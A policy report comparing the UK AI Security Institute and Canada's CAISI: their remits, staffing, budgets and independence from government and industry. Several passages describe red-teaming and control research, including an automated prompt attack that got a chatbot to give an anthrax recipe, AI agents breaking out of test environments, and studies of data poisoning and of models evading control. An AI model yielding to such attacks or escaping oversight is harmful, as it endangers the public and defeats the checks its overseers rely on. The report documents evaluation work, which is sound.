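# Government capacity to evaluate and regulate advanced AI: what the UK and Canada have built

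## Why governments test advanced AI, and how the UK and Canada began

Governments test advanced AI to find out for themselves what it can do and how it could cause harm, instead of relying on the companies that build it. In November 2023, the UK opened the first state institute for this work, the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Canada opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) a year later. Both bodies study AI systems and advise their governments, but neither can order a company to do anything.

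Governments are testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The companies that train and release these models are called developers. Frontier models are hard to test largely because they are general-purpose. An inspector can check a braking system against its one intended use, but a frontier model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, so nobody can list in advance everything worth checking.

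### What a test involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, an account of AISI's work by its then director and its chief technology officer, describes three methods. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to give a quick estimate of a model's abilities. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through detailed scenarios with the model. In human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with AI help, and researchers measure whether the help improved their performance.

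Ability and safeguards need separate tests, because a model may know how to do something dangerous and still refuse to do it. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test of each. To measure ability, AISI had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. To measure safeguards, four AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It declined, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

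In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its release. Developers can still fix weaknesses found at this stage, whereas a model whose files anyone can download may be impossible to recall once people have copied it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

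When AISI finds nothing alarming in such a test, this shows only that its staff did not get the model to do anything alarming with the methods and time they had. The British institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), conceded that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards work. The department (DSIT) therefore ruled out labelling any system "safe".

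### What developers know and governments do not

A developer chooses the training data, watches the model improve over months and tests it along the way, while a government may first see the model when it is released to the public. According to DSIT, most evaluations of the most advanced systems in 2023 took place inside the leading companies, with no common standard of quality or consistency, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

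Developers told a House of Commons committee in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models, and they may have been sincere. But the committee also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the inquiry, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The value of the developers' promise therefore depends on the definition of "unsafe", which each company currently writes for itself.

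Developers also have gaps in their knowledge. Sunak recalled a 2023 meeting in Downing Street at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. DSIT argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A company with no access to secret material may not know which missing detail would matter to a real weapons programme. This is a better argument for state testing than distrust of companies, since it would hold even if every developer were honest.

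Accounts differ on how much of the gap testing has closed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its collaborations with companies give it privileged access to their approaches to development. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. Both accounts may be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Either way, AISI learns about models mostly by testing them from outside.

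### Abilities move faster than laws

The second half of the problem is that AI has developed faster than governments have legislated. Canada's government tabled a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), in June 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, while the bill was still at an early stage, and the bill died in January 2025 without being passed. Three years after the UK government founded its institute, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

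AI can change a great deal in six months, a short time compared with those years. AISI's leaders wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and the AI Security Institute (2026) and Downing Street published the letter the next day. According to a summary by Inc. Russia (2026), they wrote that Claude models did the main part of the work, under human supervision, in fewer than 1% of Anthropic's research tasks in February 2026 and in 26% by August. If AI helps to build its successors, the interval between generations could shrink further, and AISI's leaders warned that progress might speed up substantially as early as 2027.

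Those figures come from Anthropic. AISI acknowledged that many of its statistics rest on developers' internal estimates, so the best-equipped government testing body still relied largely on the companies' numbers for one of the most important questions before it.

The letter also described a change that weakens pre-deployment testing. Developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A test shortly before the public launch then comes late, and an unreleased model may not be tested at all. The letter said it was possible, though "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities would outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this part to a parliamentary committee, and The Straits Times quoted it in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter also noted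 that shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress. This uncertainty strengthens the case for testing, because a government that does not know how fast a technology is moving has more reason to measure it.

### Measuring, setting rules and enforcing them

Public debate often conflates three jobs. The first is testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. The second is setting rules, which means deciding how much risk society will accept and what developers must do about it. The third is enforcing those rules when a company doesn't want to follow them.

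The anthrax test shows how measuring a risk differs from judging whether it is acceptable and from enforcing that judgment. AISI's staff got the recipe out of the chatbot and could record how much effort it took. Further testing can't settle whether a chatbot that yields to that much effort should be on sale, because the answer depends on how much danger people will tolerate in return for a useful product. If someone with authority did decide that the protection was too weak, somebody would still have to make the company withdraw or repair the model. At present, AISI shares its findings with the developer, and the developer tries to fix the problem. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, describes companies as cooperative on this point, but their cooperation is voluntary.

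AISI and CAISI evaluate advanced AI and do the research that supports evaluation, but they do not regulate it. DSIT stated at the outset that the British institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Ilott and Leung add that its tests are not "government safety certificates". CAISI lists its work as research, joint testing with foreign counterparts, and guidance for developers, users and the public. Developers may ignore this guidance without penalty.

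Even ministers blur the line between testing and regulation. In September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that safe AI would require "global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation", as the Canadian Press reported in Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. But testing does not itself bind companies. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was clearer, perhaps unintentionally. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. He cited no enforceable rule, which suggests that he had none to cite.

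The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that AISI should not become a regulator, since that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The worry is reasonable, because a developer may well show less to a tester who can also punish it. The Commons committee proposed a similar split in November 2026. It wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new, separate regulator to enforce the result.

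But this separation only works if someone does the other two jobs. In the UK, ministers have not set limits for frontier models, and there is no regulator for them. AISI's measurements therefore go to a government with little power to act on them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the measuring depends on developers' goodwill.

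### The British path

The UK started with people and testing, and left the law for later.

- April 2023: the prime minister and the technology secretary announced the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government with an initial £100 million. Leading AI companies later pledged to give it priority access to their models.
- November 2023: the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, having asked developers beforehand to publish their safety policies, as the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records. Sunak used the summit to announce that the taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. By its first anniversary it had evaluated 16 models.
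- February 2025: the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* gives the reason as a focus on risks with security implications, among them chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.
- July 2026: the government announced that AISI would move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and that other departments would take over DSIT's remaining functions. The change appears in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

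DSIT gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This unusual aim for a public body explains much of what followed. To prevent surprise, the institute needs to see new models early and understand them well. Its need for the power to impose fines is less obvious, at least until it finds a problem that a developer declines to fix.

### The Canadian path

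Canada went the other way and started with the law.

- June 2022: the government tabled AIDA, which would have placed legal duties on companies that build or run AI systems.
- September 2023: with the bill still before Parliament, the government launched a voluntary code of conduct for developers and managers of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. The code had 46 signatories by March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025).
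- November 2024: the government launched CAISI with C$50 million over five years and housed it at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department.
- January 2025: AIDA died when the parliamentary session ended.
- June 2026: Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national strategy, AI for All. It promises to expand CAISI's capabilities so that it can "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models", in the words of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026).

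The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) presented CAISI as one part of a broader plan, alongside the voluntary code and the proposed act, AIDA. The act lapsed less than two months later, and CAISI continued its research without the law that was meant to accompany it. The 2026 strategy promises new privacy and online safety laws and stronger national capacity for AI safety. The Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy* interprets it as an attempt to fill the gaps that AIDA and an earlier research strategy left.

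Canada's reasons for having an institute also differ in emphasis from Britain's. In briefing lines for its minister, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) explained CAISI mainly in terms of public trust, which it regards as essential if Canadians are to adopt AI (*Question Period Note*, 2025). British ministers make that argument too, but their institute was created out of alarm about what the models might do. The difference shows in the institutes' work, as AISI became known for testing frontier models before release, whereas CAISI has so far mostly funded and directed research, while also taking part in joint testing exercises. On 3 December 2026, Solomon announced a further C$2 million for CAISI for cybersecurity research, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

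### The tasks in order

A government that wants to test advanced AI itself first needs an institution, and has to decide where it sits and what it may do. The institution needs staff who can test frontier models, and enough money and computing power to sustain their work. It also needs access to the models, preferably before release, which developers must be persuaded or compelled to give. Because the tests are meant to draw out dangerous abilities, the institution has to contain them, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports that AI agents have already broken out of test environments. The results are useful only if someone in government uses them to make decisions, and enforcing a decision that a developer dislikes takes legal powers. Those powers don't extend abroad, and most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so the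 UK and Canada need other governments to cooperate. Canada took up the legal powers first and lost them. The UK has followed the sequence more closely but has not got past the legal powers.

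## Choosing the institution: where it sits and what it may do

A government that sets up a testing body has to decide where in the state to put it, whether it can give companies orders, who will do the technical work, and how many kinds of harm it should look for. The UK and Canada each put theirs inside a ministry and gave it no power over companies. They differ mainly in who does the testing and what they count as a safety problem.

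### The choices and the reasons for them

A team is quickest to set up inside a ministry, because ministers can create it by announcement, without waiting for legislation. Its staff can also brief ministers directly. But a later minister can rename the team, move it or change its priorities just as quickly. An arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day, is better protected from such changes and can more easily publish findings that embarrass the government. However, it takes longer to set up, and its staff may be further from the people who make decisions.

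The United States instead put its testing centre in its standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement. Such an agency is good at questions of method, and NIST has published guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. The government can use tests at that point to influence a developer without any regulatory power, because it is a customer.

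A standards body can still be close to politics. The centre compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on almost every measure. According to GovCon Exec, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may be sound, but a foreign buyer has some reason to wonder whether Lutnick would have publicised a result that embarrassed American companies.

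The EU AI Office has legal power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, so it can demand information that AISI can only request. ITPro's *Reports* noted in August 2026 that parts of the Act requiring model testing and transparency had come into effect. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which shows that a body can have strong powers without being independent of politicians.

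Some in Britain want AISI to become a regulator too. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article in the Labour Party grassroots outlet LabourList, argued that AISI's technical expertise made it well placed for the job. That expertise is an advantage because a new regulator would have to compete with AISI for the same few specialists. The usual objection, raised by the Tony Blair Institute, is that developers would trust AISI less if it became a regulator.

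In October 2025, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. She replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This works for an AI tool that reads medical scans, because it has an obvious regulator, but less well for a frontier model, whose flaws can appear in every sector at once.

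A government can give the work to a central team or to outside laboratories. A central team can handle secret material, keep its tools and skills from one test to the next, and examine a model in the days before its release. A developer won't delay a launch to fit a university's grant cycle. But outside laboratories bring in many more specialists, who can pursue questions that nobody in government has thought to ask.

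A central team does not have to run every test itself. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to focus on developing standards and leave most assessments to developers and a market of independent assessors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could set the requirements for such assessors, with the UK's national accreditation service certifying the firms that meet them. They add that this would take AISI beyond its present remit and require a deliberate political decision. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

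The range of harms the institution covers also matters. A narrow remit lets a small staff become very good at a few kinds of test, which helps because testing a model for weapons knowledge takes different skills from testing it for bias against job applicants. But a broad remit covers the harms that most people are more likely to encounter.

### AISI, a "startup in the government"

The AI Security Institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government", with the state's authority and the private sector's expertise and speed. Its own staff do most of the testing, which includes checking whether models behave as intended and whether they could evade human control or influence people's views.

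AISI also funds outside research, though on a smaller scale. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for work on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists CAISI, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI against becoming a research funder because doing so could overstretch its technical staff, who are its most important asset. Anthropic's backing raises another difficulty, since AISI tests Anthropic's models.

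For a research team, AISI has had unusually direct access to the prime minister. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. She reported to him and to the technology secretary, and split her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). This direct access depended on one person. In September 2026 Leung gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course".

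The break-up of DSIT in July moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI on 30 November, the day after AISI wrote to him, and will chair it. AISI's warnings can now reach the top of government quickly.

Critics of the move included AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and the former government AI adviser Matt Clifford called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake". Downing Street replied that spreading DSIT's functions across government would make technology an engine of growth. That may be true, but it doesn't address Hogarth's warning about losing staff, which matters a good deal to AISI because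 it depends on people who could earn more elsewhere.

### What the 2025 change of name altered

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said that the staff were scientists, not politicians, and that they were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

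The remit still included the possibility that AI could undermine human control, although a security institute might have dealt only with criminals and hostile states. Kyle said in his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The government also announced closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

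Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change" and that the new name described what the team had always done. That is mostly true of the testing but less true of the mandate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had originally asked the institute to develop "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding AI's risks, a phrase broad enough to include bias. AISI still does some social research, studying how AI influences people and how society can adapt to it.

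Critics thought the government had changed the institute's priorities as well as its name. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) describes the government as putting national security ahead of wider social harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready. It wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced one such partnership, an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth, on the same day as the new name.

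Others welcomed the narrower focus, including Suzanne Button of the software company Elastic, who told SC Media UK that it was a pragmatic response to immediate risks. But the Tony Blair Institute, which is not hostile to the industry, had cautioned five months earlier against defining AISI's role solely in terms of national security.

The government replied that DSIT handled bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This division of labour was reasonable, but it depended on other teams doing the work, and DSIT no longer exists as a separate department. The British body with early access to frontier models does not focus on whether they discriminate.

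### CAISI, a policy office with two research streams

Canada's institute is closer to a research programme than to a testing laboratory. A small office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) handles policy and international relations, and most of the research takes place elsewhere, according to the department's briefing for the minister.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, runs one stream, in which researchers propose their own projects. It does so under a contribution agreement, a federal funding contract with conditions. The stream draws on the country's three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and Vector in Toronto. In the other stream, the government chooses the projects, and its own research organisation, the National Research Council, carries them out with partners.

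Canada usually runs AI policy through outside organisations. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* describes a programme that the department delivered mainly through agreements with CIFAR and other intermediaries. CAISI could therefore start work without first building a laboratory.

The CIFAR stream has funded ten smaller projects, announced in June 2025, on subjects such as misinformation and AI models that reflect human values. Two larger research networks followed in November, one on AI-generated material in the justice system and the other on AI that works poorly for speakers of minority dialects. Canada was thus treating a form of bias as a safety problem nine months after Britain removed bias from its institute's remit. CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) also lists a later award of over C$1 million for "sociotechnical challenges".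 The National Research Council had 13 projects under way by late 2025, including work on deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for testing models.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) has a smaller output, and much of it is joint work. It contributed in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual tests led by Singapore and the UK. With other institutes, it published test results and an inventory of risk-assessment tools in February 2025. That July, it published a research agenda on AI-generated content, which it had led with Australia for the International Network, the group of government AI institutes. Its first blog post, in July 2026, was about what evaluators should disclose about their tests. Neither its website nor the minister's briefing lists a frontier model that CAISI has tested alone.

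Descriptions of CAISI have often made it sound more like AISI than it is. Hemmadi's *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* introduced it as an organisation that would test models, and the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) lists technical evaluation first among its activities. The expansion that the government promised in June 2026 would bring CAISI closer to these descriptions, since it is partly for model evaluations and monitoring new risks, according to Blakes' *Canada's AI for All Strategy*.

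British experience may help Canada. In October 2026 the two governments agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Their statement, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (ISED, 2026), credits Canada with strength in research and the UK with expertise in testing. Canada's design makes good use of its universities and may produce better tests in a few years, but it is less useful to a minister who needs to know this week what a new model can do.

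### Should AISI have a law of its own?

Ministers created AISI and could close it. If it had a statutory footing, an act of Parliament would set out its purpose and status, and only Parliament could change that act. In September 2024, the media reported that the government planned to make AISI an arm's-length body in its forthcoming AI bill. More than two years later, the UK still has no such law. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025), a petition for a statutory AISI with teams inside existing regulators, had 15 signatures at one count, so it put little public pressure on ministers.

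In a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, the Tony Blair Institute argued that AISI should have operational freedom and limited political control. The paper says the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was less effective because it never became independent as planned. It considers the National Data Guardian a better model. The Guardian's office has statutory independence from the health department and issues guidance, while a separate regulator holds the enforcement powers.

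The first objection to legislating is that it could slow the AISI down. Kyle could add a criminal misuse team by announcing it, whereas a tightly written act might have forced him to go back to Parliament first. The paper proposes keeping technical details out of the act and letting expert bodies settle them. This solves most of the problem, but the bill itself would still take time to pass. An independent AISI might also lose some of its closeness to the prime minister, which has been one of its main strengths.

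The other objection is that developers might trust AISI less if it had a basis in law, and AISI sees models before release because companies choose to show them. But the Tony Blair Institute thought that distance from politicians would help AISI keep a productive relationship with industry. The worry about trust is a good argument against letting AISI punish companies but a weak one against protecting it from ministers. The two proposals are easy to confuse because both require an act of Parliament.

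Making AISI permanent would not guarantee it access to American models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, which regained access only after 17 days. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A short act that fixed AISI's purpose and its right to publish, but left its methods open, would still protect it from the next reorganisation, which seems worth some delay.

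### Signs of a bad design

A remit that shifts with ministers' priorities is a warning sign. AISI got a new name in 2025 and a new department in 2026. In November 2026 Burnham offered its expertise to other countries and told it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Each decision is defensible, but together they mean that AISI's staff cannot be sure what they will be working on in two years, which hurts long research projects first. In Canada, Global News reported that CAISI's latest funding, for cyber defence research, came days after the government disclosed an attack on its own systems. The research is probably useful, but an institute whose priorities follow the news will be poorly prepared for dangers that have not yet been in the news.

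Another sign is a department that both promotes AI and checks its safety. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and to help Canadian AI companies grow into "champions". Cohere, the country's best-known model developer, has a research and testing agreement with CAISI. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a Cohere model, ISED would have to decide how openly to report a result that could hurt a company it wants to succeed.

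The UK has a similar arrangement at the centre of government. AISI has moved into the same part of government as the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is meant to spread the use of AI and promote growth. Narayan leads the taskforce, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026), and also speaks publicly for AISI's testing. DSIT had also combined promoting AI with testing it, so the conflict between these aims existed before the move and remains.

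Both governments respond with the argument about public trust. In the words of the Canadian strategy, "Trust is not a brake on innovation." This is often true, but not when a test result would delay a product that the same department is promoting. The conflict would then show in findings published late, in softened language or not at all. Neither AISI nor CAISI can currently block a release, so the stakes of any single finding are fairly low. They would rise sharply if either government gave its institute, or the department that houses it, the power to act on test results.

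## Staff, money and computing power

AISI does most of its testing itself, so it has to compete with the leading AI companies for specialists. CAISI mostly pays outside researchers and needs fewer specialists on staff. This explains part of the difference between their budgets, but the UK has also decided to spend more.

### The people a testing body needs

Machine-learning researchers are the obvious hires. A team made up only of them would struggle to judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen was any good, or to explain the answer to a minister. A full team has these roles:

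- Evaluation engineers build the tests and the software that runs them. DSIT's advert for a research engineer at AISI welcomed experience in data engineering and in putting machine-learning models into use.
- Machine-learning researchers design the experiments and work out whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was bad. For these posts DSIT looked for people who had worked with large models and high-performance computing.
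- Cyber, chemical and biological specialists know what a real attack requires, so they can tell a useful answer from one that merely sounds expert.
- Statisticians work out how many attempts a test needs and whether a difference between two models is just chance. AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, lists new statistical methods for checking the reliability of evaluators among the year's achievements.
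- Security staff protect unreleased models and dangerous results from theft. AISI's recruits include a chief information security officer, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025).
- Policy staff turn results into advice that a minister can use. The AI Security Institute draws some of them from Downing Street and the national security services.

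Some questions also require social scientists. For example, AISI ran a study with more than 76,000 participants to find out how well AI can change people's minds.

### How AISI hired a hundred specialists

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became AISI, the department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). DSIT's annual report (2026) put AISI's technical staff at over 100.

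Normal recruitment would have made this growth very hard. The civil service usually has to fill posts through fair and open competition, but AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission enforces the recruitment rules and can legally make exceptions to them, and AISI asked it for help in 2024.

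The Commission and AISI tried out "class approvals". The Commission approved in advance a type of post and a way of filling it, and AISI could then appoint a small number of people within those limits. In return, AISI put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly on the appointments. The Commission later raised the department's allowance and extended the scheme to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for more senior posts, so outsiders can see how often AISI appoints people without open competition.

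However, these jobs are temporary. The Civil Service Commission lists research engineers, a senior research scientist and even the chief information security officer on 24-month terms. A recruit who spends the first few months learning the tools and waiting for security clearance does not have much of the term left.

AISI also had to supplement civil service pay to hire technical staff. Most of its technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers who want to work on controlling AI agents. At the top level, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance", which almost doubles the pay. The employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary. By comparison, DSIT advertised a salary of £44,620 for a non-technical post leading AISI's work on pay.

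Even so, the developers can pay more. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science office, told Congress that people with the skills to test AI could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The CAISI in that headline is the US testing centre, which then shared its initials with the Canadian institute. AISI has the same problem, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the same city.

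AISI could probably afford higher salaries. A hundred technical staff on the top salary would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions, about a quarter of its budget. But a minister would struggle to defend paying a civil servant several hundred thousand pounds, whatever that person could earn at OpenAI.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers researchers things that a developer can't. They see unreleased models from several companies, while a developer's staff normally see only their own. AISI also promises freedom from "product pressure" and the chance to publish. This will appeal to some excellent researchers, though those with large financial commitments may give more weight to pay.

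In May 2024 the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, to recruit there and work more closely with the Americans. The later notice offers posts in London and, in some cases, six other British cities, but doesn't mention San Francisco. AISI may be able to hire people of any nationality, although it strongly prefers candidates who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. That preference presumably rules out some of the foreign specialists the institute hoped to attract.

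### Keeping the staff

There seems to be no public figure for staff turnover at AISI, so it is hard to tell how well the pay and short terms are working. The publicly visible departures are among senior staff. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, who wrote AISI's account of its first year in November 2024, have both since left their full-time posts. AISI now describes Geoffrey Irving, who helped build its research programme, as its former chief scientist.

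DSIT's principal risks for 2025–26 included failing to build sufficient skills, particularly digital ones. During the same year it closed another risk, that falling wellbeing and rising absence among staff would weaken the department. Its annual report came out on 14 July 2026, the month the government announced the department's break-up. Hogarth has warned that reorganisations drive civil servants away, which suggests that the Cabinet Office should reopen the wellbeing and absence risk.

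Some turnover is useful. Kratsios wants the US testing centre to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", and a researcher who has just left a developer knows how companies build models today, which a civil servant with ten years' service may not. A team can manage with two-year stays if it writes down its methods and staggers the departures. But a group hired at the same time on identical terms may also leave together.

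### Closeness to industry

AISI has recruited many of its leaders from the companies it tests. Leung led OpenAI's governance team, and Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Beaumont had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, a government intelligence agency.

Campaigners objected before AISI opened. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) pointed to Paul Christiano, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 and later took a central role in the taskforce. The taskforce was about to work closely with OpenAI, and The Citizens found it unclear whether Christiano still had a financial interest in the company. The question is fair for anyone who tests a former employer's products, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares.

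Hogarth has outside interests too, as a partner in the investment firm Plural. When he became chair, the department's most senior official agreed measures with him to manage possible conflicts of interest. Such measures can keep a chair out of particular decisions, but they do less to address a shared outlook, which is harder to declare.

People also move from government to industry. Matt Clifford, the former government AI adviser, resigned as chair of ARIA, a public research agency, because of a job at Anthropic. ARIA licenses Anthropic's technology, and Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November 2026 while the government looked for a successor, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, has since taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft.

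Outside organisations have also placed people in AISI's former parent department. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* revealed that the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology had sent senior staff to work there, and that the technology company Faculty had embedded an employee. The Tony Blair Institute's placements are relevant because it has also published advice on how independent AISI should be.

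The usual reply is that the expertise is in the companies, so a government that refused to hire from them would have an independent team that lacked the skills to do the work. AISI has also found gaps in every leading model's safeguards, which one would not expect from a captured institute. And its researchers have worked on problems before the developers acted on them. According to *Reflections on AISI*, an essay by a researcher who came to the institute from DeepMind, no developer had defences when AISI began studying how to control AI systems that might misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor for such misbehaviour.

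That reply deals well with where the staff came from but less well with where they will go next. A researcher on a 24-month term will soon need another job, and the likeliest employers are the companies whose models the researcher is testing. This could matter even if nobody is corrupt, because a harsh report may feel a little more awkward to write in month 20 than in month two. A compulsory wait before joining a developer would reduce the temptation but also put off applicants. Longer contracts might do more good with fewer drawbacks.

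Joint research also ties AISI to the developers whose models it tests. In late 2025 AISI began a partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications, and it has worked with Anthropic to study how small amounts of corrupted data can affect a model's training. Beaumont counts both among the year's successes, and they may well be scientific successes. But staff who write a paper with a developer should probably not test its next model.

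### What each government spends

In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published planned budgets for AISI of £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. The department described the later sums as enough "to maintain current operations", although they are 9% lower in cash terms than the 2025/26 budget. The £240 million total for those four years is about 0.4% of the department's research budget.

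The government changed its mind a year later, and its October 2026 budget gave AISI another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the sum but not the period it covers. The money would raise AISI's budget by half if spread over four years, or double it if spread over two. The announcement came days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

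The technology industry's trade association, techUK, had asked for this increase. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase "a welcome win" and described AISI as one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally. Companies may want a respected tester because its work makes customers trust their products. They may also find it easier to support a tester that has no legal powers.

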